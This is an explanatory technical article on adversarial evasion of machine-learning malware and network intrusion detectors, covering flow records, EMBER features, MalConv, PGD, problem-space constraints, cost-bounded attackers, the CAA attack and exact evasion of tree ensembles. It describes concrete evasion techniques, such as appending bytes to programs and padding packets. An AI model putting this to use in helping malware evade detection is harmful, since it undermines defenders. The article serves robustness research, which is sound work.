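# Adversarial robustness of security classifiers that read flow records, feature tables and raw bytes

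## What do these classifiers read, and how can they be fooled?

Malware detectors and network intrusion detectors classify programs and connections as malicious or benign. For many years vendors did this mainly with signatures, hand-written rules that each recognise a small family of known malware. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual argument for machine learning, which is that signatures tend to miss new malware even when it does the same thing as old malware, and millions of new samples appear every day. A classifier trained on labelled examples can score a previously unseen file or connection. But whoever controls the malicious input can keep altering it until its score is low enough to be labelled benign. Altering an input at test time so that a trained classifier mislabels it is called an evasion attack, and the altered input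 is called an adversarial example.

Researchers developed most defences against such attacks using images. A photograph is a grid of numbers, each of which can change slightly with little consequence. Windows programs and summaries of network connections can't be altered as freely.

### From packets to a flow record

Many intrusion detectors read flow records rather than the contents of packets. Each record is a table row that summarises one connection, with fields such as packet counts, sizes, timings and flags. *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025) describes CICFlowMeter, a popular tool for producing these records. The first packet sets the forward direction, from source to destination, and replies count as backward traffic. The tool then computes more than 80 statistics, many of them separately for each direction. A TCP record usually ends when a packet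 closes the connection, but UDP has no closing packet, so the tool ends a UDP record after a timeout. *AntibotV* (2024), a study of botnets in vehicle networks, gives 600 seconds as an example.

Suppose a client sends three packets of 60, 60 and 480 bytes, the server answers with two of 60 and 1,200 bytes, and the exchange lasts half a second. Under the feature definitions in *rCamInspector* (2025), a paper on detecting spy cameras, the row for this exchange would hold a duration of 500,000 microseconds and forward packet lengths with a maximum of 480, a minimum of 60 and a mean of 200. It would also hold rates of 3,720 bytes and 10 packets per second, and a mean gap between packets of 125,000 microseconds. The row doesn't include the individual packets, so many different exchanges would produce the same one. It is also possible to write a row that no exchange could produce, such as one with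 a mean packet length above its maximum.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained detectors on such rows from CIC-IDS2017, a public benchmark of five days of benign and attack traffic. Zaro used a release that corrects errors in the original flows and labels, and removed columns that never vary, along with addresses, ports and timestamps, which can leak the label. This left 82 numbers per flow.

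Two of Zaro's detectors were tree ensembles, classifiers that combine many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a fixed threshold, and every path through the tests ends at a leaf that holds a number. In a random forest, each tree learns from its own random sample of the data, and the forest averages the trees' results. Zaro used 100 trees. Gradient-boosted trees are built one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones leave, and their outputs are added together. Zaro built 300 of these with the XGBoost library, each up to eight tests deep. In both ensembles, the score stays flat while a feature moves between two thresholds and jumps when the feature crosses one, so it gives no slope to attacks that need one to follow.

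### From a program to a feature vector

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. Microsoft's specification puts an MS-DOS header and stub at the front, for compatibility only, followed by the PE header, the section headers and the contents. According to *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 Windows malware detectors, the headers hold the metadata that the operating system needs to start the program, a section table gives each section's location in the file, and the sections hold compiled code, resources and initial values. It also describes the overlay, extra bytes that may follow the last section and that the Windows loader ignores.

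A static detector scores this file without running it. The alternative, running the program inside an instrumented virtual machine, takes far more computation. Raff and colleagues also point out that some malware detects the instrumentation and changes its behaviour.

A feature-based classifier reads hand-designed measurements of the file. The best-known set comes from *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), which provides features for 1.1 million PE files and lists the raw values for one of them. That file is a 33,334-byte console program that takes up 45,056 bytes in memory, imports 41 functions and has no digital signature. Its code section occupies 3,584 bytes and has an entropy of 6.37 bits per byte. An entropy of 8 would mean the bytes look random, as they do in compressed or encrypted content. The file contains 3,818 zero bytes and 170 printable strings, none of which contains a web address.

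The extraction code hashes names to turn them into numbers like the other measurements. A fixed function assigns each pair of library and imported function to one of 1,024 bins, which are entries in the vector, and library names get another 256 bins. Three groups of features can be computed without parsing the file format: a histogram of the 256 byte values, a 16-by-16 grid that relates byte values to the entropy of the 2,048-byte window around them, and statistics on the printable strings. With the general file information and the header, section and export features, the vector has 2,351 numbers. Anderson and Roth used the LightGBM library to train 100 gradient-boosted trees, with 31 leaves each, that compute a single score from the vector. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current version of the feature set, which has 2,568 dimensions, along with a new collection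 of 3.2 million files.

### From a program to a sequence of bytes

A byte-level classifier reads the raw file as a sequence, without the measurements. Raff and colleagues wanted to avoid parsing because malware often breaks the format's rules, which makes reliable parsers hard to write and maintain. Their network, MalConv, remains the standard example, although *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes how later byte-level detectors moved from convolutional networks to transformers.

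MalConv takes an input of fixed size, which is 2 MB in the version that *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) describes. Shorter files are padded and longer ones are truncated. The first layer replaces each byte with a learned vector of eight numbers, called its embedding. Using the byte's value directly would imply that 65 is closer in meaning to 66 than to 200. This is false for bytes, because the same value may be a letter in a string, part of an instruction or a pixel in an icon.

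The network then applies 128 filters, which are pattern detectors that each read the file in non-overlapping windows of 500 bytes. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) describes the convolution as gated, meaning that two convolutional layers run side by side and the output of one, which lies between 0 and 1, scales the output of the other. Each filter therefore yields one activation per window. The 33,334-byte program from EMBER would fill 67 windows, and a 2 MB file about 4,000.

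Global max-pooling then keeps only the largest activation of each filter, wherever in the file it occurred. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) stresses that this step discards location and structure. It leaves 128 numbers, which a final fully connected stage converts into a probability of malware. Raff and colleagues chose this design because the contents of a PE file can sit in almost any order, so an informative pattern may appear anywhere. The pattern may also appear only once, and averaging over the file would dilute it. But the design also means that at most 128 windows determine the score of even the largest file, and that new bytes anywhere the network reads, including the overlay, can replace an existing maximum.

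Raff and colleagues traced MalConv's surviving activations in 224 programs and found that 58 to 61% came from the PE header, with the rest spread over code, resources and data. They took this as a sign that MalConv used information from more of the file, since an older method based on short byte strings had relied almost entirely on the header. They also expected MalConv to be considerably harder to evade than that method, which a single changed byte could disrupt. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* presented an evasion attack on MalConv within half a year.

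### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector flags every input whose score is at or above its decision threshold. The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. In Anderson and Roth's test, a threshold of 0.871 kept the false positive rate under 0.1% and caught 92.99% of the malware, while allowing a false positive rate of up to 1% raised detection above 98.2%. Their test set contained 100,000 benign files, so the extra five points of detection came with up to 1,000 false alarms instead of fewer than 100.

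MalConv, trained on the files behind the same dataset, reached 92.2% and 97.3% at those two limits. Its training took ten days on two graphics cards, while the trees trained in three hours after 20 hours of feature extraction on a laptop. The accuracy gap is small, and Anderson and Roth had tuned neither model. They also called their dataset relatively easy, because every malicious file in it had been flagged by more than 40 antivirus vendors.

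Joyce and colleagues' LightGBM model detects 94.48% of malware at a 1% false positive rate on files from the twelve weeks after its training data. To test it on harder cases, they collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had flagged at first. On these files, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the trade-off between catching malware and raising false alarms (1 is perfect), fell from 0.9971 to 0.5722. Part of that fall occurred because the test mixed few malicious files with 303,000 benign ones. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the mix, fell much less, from 0.9969 to 0.9542. The model still performed worse on these files, even though nobody was attacking it in particular.

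Zaro set the threshold for network flows at the 99th percentile of scores on benign validation traffic, aiming for 1% false positives. Both tree ensembles, a random forest and XGBoost, then detected at least 99.99% of known attacks. Zaro treats this detection rate as an upper bound because near-identical flows from one attack session could appear in both the training and the test data. When Zaro split the data by time, false positives rose to 1.6% for the random forest and 1.4% for XGBoost.

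To evade detection, an attacker only has to bring a malicious program's score below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.871, a program that scores 0.95 has only to reach 0.87, which still looks suspicious. A strict limit on false alarms makes evasion easier because it raises the threshold. Attackers mostly try to make malicious files pass as benign, and *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) notes that they have little incentive to get benign files flagged. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under a specified attack, therefore often amounts to the detection rate on altered malicious inputs.

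### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and its parameters and can compute how the score responds to any change in the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the output, which may be a score or just a verdict. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, finds inputs that fool it, and relies on the same inputs fooling the target, so the search requires no access to the target. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has a heading for each in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but usage in the literature is looser, and some papers count transfer attacks as black-box. Zaro ran all three types, with white-box attacks on two neural networks, score queries against every model, and examples transferred from a small substitute network.

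### The image setting behind the defences

Defences for image classifiers start from a limit on how much an attacker may change the input. An L_p norm measures the size of a change: L_2 is straight-line distance, L_0 counts the altered coordinates, and L-infinity is the largest change to any one coordinate. The L-infinity ball of radius ε around an image contains every image in which no value differs from the original by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour pictures, the most commonly reported limit is 8/255, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). This lets each of a picture's 3,072 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 255, rise or fall by up to 8. The paper considers changes of this size unrealistically strong because even simple detectors spot the altered pictures, so the choice of 8/255 is partly a convention even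 for images.

The standard way to search the ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the attack that a defence should withstand. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

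Here x is the original image, x^t the current version, y the correct label and θ the model's parameters. The loss L is large when the model's answer is wrong. Its gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same step α. The projection Π then moves any value that has left the allowed region x + S, here the ball, back to its edge. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues began at a random point in the ball and took seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of the full size ε, which cut an ordinary digit classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4% at a budget of 0.3.

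PGD needs gradients, so it is a white-box attack unless the attacker takes them from a substitute model, which makes the attack much weaker. Mądry and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network hardened by adversarial training, which means training on examples that PGD generates. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% after seven PGD steps against the network itself, to 64.2% on examples made on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% on examples made on a copy without the hardening.

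This method makes three assumptions. The sign step shifts every coordinate, so every coordinate must be free to move. The projection limits only distance, so every point in the ball must be a legal input. Finally, a change within the budget must preserve the picture's content, and therefore its correct label. Mądry and colleagues rely on this last assumption when they justify the ball as a stand-in for perceptual similarity.

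Security inputs violate each of these assumptions. Zaro counts 42 of the 82 flow features as under an attacker's control, since the attacker cannot set the victim's replies or the TCP flags. Huang and colleagues observe that adding 0.07 to a byte does not produce a valid byte. Shifting a sequence by one position can also move it outside the allowed perturbation ball, even though its content has hardly changed. Nor does distance show how much damage a change does. A step of 0.2 in Zaro's rescaled feature space multiplies a typical flow feature by about 1.9, while one wrong byte can stop a program from running.

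## Which changes to a flow or a program are valid?

A valid perturbation is a change that produces a possible input and preserves the attack's function. For images, a pixel range and a distance limit nearly determine which changes are valid. Changes to flows and programs must meet several further conditions, and a change that fails any one of them is useless to an attacker.

### The rules a flow record obeys

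Some features are immutable, meaning the attacker cannot change them at all. In Zaro's flow records, these include the protocol fields, initial window sizes, TCP flags and the victim's replies. The boundary is not clean, because Zaro lets the attacker change bytes per second and the packet-length statistics of the whole flow, although both depend partly on the victim's replies. Other features can change in only one direction. In an example from *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019), an attacker may add calls to system functions to a program but not remove them.

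Values also have types. A packet count is a whole number, so Zaro rounds integer features after each perturbation. A categorical feature takes one of a fixed set of values with no order among them. The protocol field holds 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP, but 11 does not mean something halfway between them. Models often read such a feature in one-hot form, as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the category. A gradient step can turn (0, 1, 0, 0) into something like (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0), which corresponds to no category. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that standard distances cannot determine whether switching a payment device from an Android phone to an iPhone is an imperceptible change.

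Numeric features must also stay within valid ranges. A duration, for example, cannot be negative. Zaro also clips every value to the range found in the training data. This limit is convenient, but networks don't impose it, so an attacker can send a longer flow than any in that data.

Relations between features are harder to respect, because a change that is valid for each feature alone can still break them. For example, a minimum cannot exceed a mean, and bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) count such relations for several datasets in *Tabular Bench*, a benchmark of attacks on neural networks that read tables. Their botnet traffic dataset has 756 features and 360 linear constraints, and their phishing URL dataset has 63 features and 14. The malware dataset has only seven constraints, but Simonetto and colleagues consider it the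 hardest of their datasets to attack, because each constraint involves most of its 24,222 features.

An attacker may not know the relations between features. Simonetto and colleagues describe credit-scoring systems in which the applicant controls some features and the lender derives others with formulas the applicant never sees. If a submitted row violates a constraint, a monitoring system can quarantine it. When the defender's own tool computes the row from captured packets, the row is always consistent, so a flow detector does not need this check.

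Finally, the altered attack must still work. If an attacker slows a flood of requests to the pace of ordinary browsing, the resulting row may be consistent and look benign, but the flood no longer overwhelms the server. Rules about the columns of a table cannot catch this, since the row does not record whether the attack succeeded.

### A flow of ten packets

Suppose a one-way flow has 10 packets that carry 4,000 bytes in 2 seconds. Its row lists a mean packet length of 400 bytes and rates of 2,000 bytes and 5 packets per second. The detector would label the flow benign if the mean were 420 bytes, but changing only that field produces an impossible row, because 10 packets with a mean of 420 bytes total 4,200 bytes and the row still lists 4,000.

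The attacker can't reach a mean packet length of 420 bytes by sending the same 4,000 bytes in a different number of packets, because nine packets give a mean of 444.4 and ten give 400. Padding every packet with 20 bytes does reach 420, but it also raises the total to 4,200 bytes and the rate to 2,100 bytes per second, and it lengthens the shortest and longest packets by 20 bytes each. The spread of packet lengths stays the same, and so does the packet rate if the longer packets are sent on the original schedule. Whether the attack still works depends on the protocol, because some message formats have room for content that the receiver ignores, while in others the extra bytes would cause an error.

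The possible change alters at least five fields and the impossible one alters only one, so an L_0 budget would favour the impossible change. An L-infinity budget on the percentage changes in the total, mean and rate could not distinguish the two, because the largest change is 5% in both.

By the same arithmetic, an L-infinity box around a flow contains mostly impossible rows. If the packet count and duration are fixed and the total, mean and rate can each vary by up to 5%, the total can take 401 whole values between 3,800 and 4,200. If the record stores the mean to a tenth of a byte and the rate to half a byte per second, those fields also have 401 values each, and the box contains about 64 million combinations. But each total allows exactly one mean and one rate, so only 401 combinations are possible, or about one in 161,000. If the fields were continuous, the possible rows would form a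 line through the box and take up none of its volume.

Although attacks do not pick rows at random, the usual ones do not aim for possible rows. Zaro's budgets apply on a rescaled logarithmic scale, where steps of the same size multiply different features by different factors. At a budget of 0.2, the factor for a full step is between 1.4 and 2.8 for the middle half of the changeable features. An attack that raises both the total and the mean by a full step therefore usually raises them by different factors, which is impossible if the packet count stays the same.

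Zaro measured how often altered flows violate eight identities that follow from CICFlowMeter's formulas. Every unaltered test flow satisfied all eight. At the smallest budget, 0.05, the share of altered flows that violated a given identity, averaged over the eight, was between 74% and 81%, even though Zaro had clipped and rounded the values and put each minimum, mean and maximum in order. The share that violated at least one identity must be at least as high as that average. Recomputing the derived fields after every step restores the identities but, as Zaro notes, does not guarantee that a real sequence of packets could produce the row.

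### From feature space to problem space

The vectors that a model reads make up the feature space, and the packets or files behind them make up the problem space. Attackers can only act in the problem space. Pierazzi and colleagues write feature extraction as a function φ that turns an object z into a vector x = φ(z). A gradient attack finds a change δ to x that would fool the model, and the attacker then needs an object whose features are x + δ. But φ generally has no inverse, because several objects can share one vector and some vectors belong to no object, as happens with flow records. For software, φ is also not differentiable, so the attacker cannot follow the gradient back through φ to learn which bytes to change.

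EMBER's hashed import features show why it is hard to turn a feature change into a program change. Many functions can share one bin, so a gradient that points towards a higher value there does not identify which function to import. An attacker who finds a function in the right bin still cannot change that feature alone, because adding the import also changes the header, the byte histogram and possibly the file size.

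Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features and write them as η. In the flow example, the mean of 420 is the intended change, and the higher total, rate, minimum and maximum are side effects. There, η is easy to calculate in advance with a few formulas. In software, however, a new function call needs parameters and supporting code, and the same addition can have different side effects in different programs. Side effects aren't chosen using a gradient, so they may raise or lower the score. But if the attacker starts from the feature change that fools the model with the greatest possible confidence, side effects can only reduce that confidence or leave it unchanged.

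A problem-space attack is then a search over sequences of transformations T:

$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \; f\left(\varphi(T(z))\right) = f\left(x + \delta^{*} + \eta\right)$$

Here δ* is the best change in feature space, and f is negative when the model assigns the label the attacker wants. The search must respect four constraints:

- **Available transformations** are the changes that the attacker can carry out automatically, such as adding content without removing any. They form the set 𝒯.
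- **Preserved semantics** means that the altered object behaves like the original. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence through a suite of tests on which both versions must agree. The claim is only as good as the tests.
- **Plausibility** means that a person who inspects the object would take it for a genuine one.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the defender's ordinary clean-up, such as deleting code that never runs, leaves the altered object as it is.

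An attack can do well on one constraint and badly on another. The attack in *Adversarial Malware Binaries* evaded MalConv by appending chosen bytes to the end of a program. Pierazzi and colleagues judge that this leaves the malicious code unaffected and has no side effects. But the attack does not address plausibility and would not survive a filter that removes redundant bytes.

Two theorems connect problem space and feature space. The first is that a problem-space attack can exist only if some change that obeys the feature constraints fools the model. A defender who rules out all such changes therefore rules out all problem-space attacks, provided the constraints allow everything attackers can actually do. The second is that a successful feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space attack only if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change. Images come close to meeting this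 condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked two Android malware detectors to test how well distance measures an attacker's effort. DREBIN is a linear classifier that reads which components an app contains, and Sec-SVM is a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, so evasion takes more changes. The attack copies code from benign apps into malicious ones, behind conditions that are never true, so the copied code never runs. The dataset held about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. The attack produced an evasive version of every malicious test app that the detector had caught, except those on which the code-analysis tool failed.

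Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, over 50 on average. It would have looked far more robust under a limit of 20 changed features, which Grosse and colleagues used in earlier work on Android malware. But the apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little in overall statistics from those that evaded DREBIN, and inserting the code took under 100 seconds in most cases. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring effort with L_p perturbations overestimates the robustness of the defence. Their evidence that the malware still worked is weaker, because it is based on the design of the inserted code and a check that the altered apps installed and started on an emulator.

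### Which bytes of a program can change?

For Windows programs, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, state the requirement as follows:

$$x_{adv} = x + \delta, \qquad \delta \in S(x), \qquad Sem(x) = Sem(x_{adv})$$

The plus sign means applying a sequence of modifications. S(x) is the set of modifications the attacker can make to this file, and Sem is what the program does.

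Some changes to a program file are valid because they alter only bytes that neither the operating system nor the program reads. These bytes usually include the overlay and header fields kept only for description or compatibility. Jurečková and colleagues simulate an attacker with a tool that adds benign content at the end of a file or in new sections, renames sections, clears debugging fields and changes code without changing its meaning. Whether a region is unused depends on the program. For example, an installer may read its data from the overlay, and overwriting that data would break the installer.

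Inserting a byte into a program file shifts every byte after it, while overwriting a byte moves nothing. Headers and code refer to other parts of the program by position, so an insertion in the middle of the file leaves many of these references pointing to the wrong place. The program will then probably fail unless the attacker corrects them. Appending bytes avoids this problem because nothing comes after them.

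Any distance that compares sequences position by position also fails when the content shifts. If an attacker puts an X in front of PACKET, the result, XPACKET, differs from the original at all seven positions, counting the new one, although the attacker added only one letter. A similar shift affects MalConv, because one inserted byte pushes a byte across every later boundary between its windows.

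Edit distance counts this insertion as one change. It is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Huang and colleagues use it to define the inputs within an attacker's reach:

$$\mathcal{N}_r(x) = \{x' : \mathrm{dist}_O(x', x) \le r\}$$

Here r is the budget and O is the set of allowed operations. Allowing only substitutions describes an attacker who overwrites content, while also allowing insertions and deletions gives the usual Levenshtein distance. Edits can also apply to units other than bytes. For example, a disassembler translates bytes back into machine instructions, so one edit can represent a change to a whole instruction.

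Edit distance suits programs better than an L_p norm does. Every member of the set it defines is a sequence of actual bytes, and the set includes files of different lengths, which an L_p ball around a fixed sequence cannot. Huang and colleagues build guarantees on edit distance. They defend it as a reasonable proxy for the effort of attacks that repeatedly make small local edits, since the distance then grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The argument is weaker for appended content, because an attacker can add thousands of bytes in one operation.

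### Budgets in money instead of distance

Kireev and colleagues propose limiting the attacker's spending directly. Early research on adversarial learning had done this, but the field largely dropped it in favour of distances after the discovery of adversarial images. Their cost function c(x, x') gives the price of turning x into x'. It can handle categories, charge differently for raising and lowering a value, and add up over several features. They define two kinds of attacker:

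$$c(x, x') \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{or} \qquad g(x') - c(x, x') \ge \tau$$

A cost-bounded attacker has a fixed budget ε. A utility-bounded attacker also considers the gain g, such as the value of a fraudulent payment, and attacks only if the profit reaches a margin τ. If altering the input does not affect the gain, the utility bound amounts to a separate budget for each input.

Their card-fraud example uses about 600,000 transactions and three changeable features. They put the cost of changing the device type at $0.10, the email domain at $0.20 and the type of payment card at about $20. The card figure comes from prices on darknet markets. With a budget of $10, an attacker can change the device and email but not the card. An attacker who only wants to break even would buy a card to make a $200 payment but not to make a $15 payment.

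At these prices, some features offer little protection. The attack with the $10 budget, which can spend at most 30 cents of it, succeeded on 45% of the transactions, averaged over three undefended models. A $30 budget, enough to buy a new card, raised this to 57%.

The defender has to estimate these prices, but a lower bound is enough, because a model that withstands an attacker who pays the lower-bound prices also withstands one who must pay more for the same changes. Kireev and colleagues still name the need for these estimates as their main limitation, since the defence relies on the right cost model and on correct values for the attacker's budget and gains.

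Unlike Pierazzi and colleagues, Kireev and colleagues do not require the altered input to keep its original meaning. They argue that any feasible input that achieves the attacker's goal within budget is a threat. This is convincing for payments, where a fraudster doesn't care which phone appears in the record. For malware, whether the file still runs becomes part of calculating the attacker's gain, because a broken file gains the attacker nothing, and somebody still has to test it. Their approach is more convincing for plausibility, which Pierazzi and colleagues make a condition. Kireev and colleagues would instead subtract the expected loss from getting caught, which seems a better description for files that only software is likely to inspect.

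Relations between features complicate costs just as they complicate distance. In their experiments, Kireev and colleagues avoided features that depend on one another and summed a separate cost for each change. For the ten-packet flow, such a sum would assign a cost to raising the mean alone, which is impossible. It would also charge separately for changes to the mean, total and rate, although padding the packets changes all three at once. The general framework lets the defender exclude impossible rows, but the defender must first write down the relations, as with distance.

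Neither a small distance nor a low cost guarantees that an attack still works, as a few cases show:

| Change | Distance | Cost to the attacker | Does the attack still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the flow's mean to 420 and change nothing else | One field, by 5% | Undefined | No, because no packets produce this row |
| Pad all ten packets by 20 bytes | At least five fields | 200 bytes of traffic | Only if the protocol tolerates padding |
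| Slow a flood to an ordinary pace | Large, in many fields | Almost nothing | No, because the server can cope |
| Substitute one byte of an instruction | Edit distance of 1 | Almost nothing | Often not, because the program may crash |
| Append 100,000 bytes to a program | Edit distance of 100,000 | Almost nothing | Usually, because nothing reads them |

A defender can tolerate some of these mismatches more easily than others. A threat model that includes impossible inputs understates a classifier's robustness, and training against those inputs may reduce accuracy to stop attacks that nobody can launch. If the threat model leaves out working attacks, it overstates robustness, as a limit of 20 changed features would have done for Sec-SVM.

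## How is robustness measured when gradients lead to invalid inputs?

A successful evasion attack proves that the classifier is vulnerable, but a failed one could mean either that the classifier is robust or that the attack searched badly. A weak attack therefore leaves robust accuracy high and makes the defence look strong.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, shows how badly a test can mislead. Take an undefended image classifier g and round each pixel value before g reads it, using a staircase function h:

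$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}, \qquad f(x) = g(h(x))$$

With c = 255, the rounding only reduces the input to 8-bit precision, so f is about as easy to fool as g. But h is constant between its steps, so the gradient of f is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Someone who ran only PGD would conclude that rounding had made the network robust.

This is an example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples even though such examples exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that defences based on gradient masking exploit weaknesses in some attacks but do not remove the adversarial examples.

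Security classifiers can have the same effect without anyone intending it. A tree ensemble's output is piecewise constant in every feature, so it has no useful gradient. A neural network that reads flow records does have one, but following it usually breaks the relations between features, and an evaluator has to discard the resulting rows. In both cases, a standard gradient attack may fail where a different search method would succeed.

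### Gradient steps that respect constraints

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, built an attack of the same name (CAA) to test neural networks that read tables. It begins with a modified PGD called CAPGD, which raises the following quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}'(x) = \ell(h(x), y) - \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}(x, \omega_i)$$

Here h is the classifier, and ℓ is large when its answer is wrong. Each penalty is zero if the row satisfies the constraint ω and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. An earlier version, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), lists the penalties. A rule a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), and an equation a = b becomes |a − b|. In its credit-scoring example, a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts, so a row with 12 open accounts and 10 in total has a penalty of 2.

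Each iteration computes a gradient step z and combines it with the previous move:

$$z^{k+1} = P\left(x^k + \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}'(x^k)\right)$$

$$x^{k+1} = R\left(P\left(x^k + \alpha(z^{k+1} - x^k) + (1-\alpha)(x^k - x^{k-1})\right)\right)$$

The projection P returns the row to the allowed L_2 ball, as in ordinary PGD. The weight α is 0.75, so a quarter of the previous move carries over. The repair step R recalculates every feature that a constraint defines as a function of other features.

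Repair would undo the impossible change to the ten-packet flow. If the attack raises only the mean packet length from 400 to 420 bytes, R divides the total by the packet count and sets the mean back to 400. If the attack raises the total to 4,200 bytes, R sets the mean to 420 and the rate to 2,100 bytes per second. Repair does not enforce inequalities; only the penalties do. Repair also runs after the projection, so it can push a row back outside the budget. CAA therefore checks every final row and counts it as a success only if it satisfies all constraints, stays within the budget and is misclassified.

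The step size starts at twice the budget. It halves when fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. CAPGD starts from both the original row and a random point in the ball. Its predecessor, CPGD, used the same penalties but started only from the original row and shrank its steps on a fixed schedule. One network, TabTransformer, recognises 93.6% of the unaltered phishing URLs in the test, 91.9% under CPGD and only 10.9% under CAPGD.

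### Genetic search on the inputs that remain

When CAPGD fails on a row, CAA runs MOEVA, an older genetic search, on that row. MOEVA keeps a population of altered copies of the row and compares them on three measures: how strongly the model still favours the correct label, how far the copy is from the original, and how badly it violates the constraints. It then mixes and mutates the better copies. In these tests it ran for 100 generations with 100 new copies each, so it scored about 10,000 candidates per row, while CAPGD takes ten steps from each starting point. MOEVA needs no gradient, so it also works on tree ensembles.

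Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural networks on each of four datasets. Two were the phishing and botnet datasets described earlier. The others were a set of 1.2 million loans, with ten relations between features, seven of them nonlinear, and a set of 91,713 intensive-care patients, with 30 linear relations between features. They altered only correctly classified rows from the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as botnet traffic, and limited each alteration to an L_2 distance of 0.5. The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of some of the networks on the two security datasets.

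| Dataset and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| Phishing, TabNet | 93.4 | 88.5 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 11.0 |
| Botnet, TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

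On the botnet data, which has 360 constraints, gradient attacks did not reduce the accuracy of any of the five networks. An evaluator who relied on them would have reported 96.1% accuracy under attack for TabNet, but the genetic search reduced that accuracy to zero.

Running CAPGD first usually saves time because it handles the easy rows quickly. CAA took 17 seconds on the phishing TabTransformer, against 75 for MOEVA alone, and was up to five times faster in other settings. On the botnet data, where CAPGD never succeeds, CAA took 8 to 16% longer than MOEVA. According to the abstract, CAA outperforms all existing attacks in 17 of the 20 settings, but the detailed results show it ahead in 14, level with MOEVA in the five botnet settings, and narrowly behind another search attack in one. The later *Tabular Bench* benchmark uses CAA as its attack.

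Even CAA can miss many adversarial examples. RLN, another of the botnet networks, kept 94.0% accuracy after 100 generations of MOEVA, but its accuracy fell below 40% after 200 generations and to zero after 1,000. TabTransformer and STG withstood even the longest search. They may be robust, or the search may still be too weak.

Results on the lending data give clearer evidence of missed adversarial examples. STG's robust accuracy was 38.5% at a budget of 1 and 48.9% at a budget of 5. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. The 48.9% figure is therefore at least ten points too high.

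CAA can also understate robustness, because it counts impossible rows as successful attacks when the written constraints omit a rule that real traffic follows.

### Exact answers for tree ensembles

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) introduced a method for finding the exact smallest change that evades a tree ensemble. The method works because a tree's output depends only on which side of each threshold a feature lies, which leaves a finite number of cases.

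For example, a detector might have two trees that read the mean packet length and the packet rate. It labels a flow malicious if the trees' outputs add up to more than zero.

- Tree 1 outputs +2 if the mean is below 420 bytes and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 outputs −1 if the mean is 450 bytes or more. Below 450, it outputs +2 if the rate is under 5.2 packets per second and −1 otherwise.

The ten-packet flow has a mean of 400 bytes and a rate of 5 packets per second, so it scores 4. The thresholds divide all flows into six regions with constant scores:

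| Mean packet length | Under 5.2 packets per second | 5.2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Below 420 bytes | 4 | 1 |
| 420 to 449.9 bytes | 1 | −2 |
| 450 bytes or more | −2 | −2 |

Suppose the distance is the largest percentage change in either feature. Raising only the mean to 450 bytes evades the detector at a distance of 12.5%. Raising the mean to 420 and the rate to 5.2 also evades it, at a distance of only 5%. Raising only the mean to 420, or only the rate to 5.2, leaves the score at 1.

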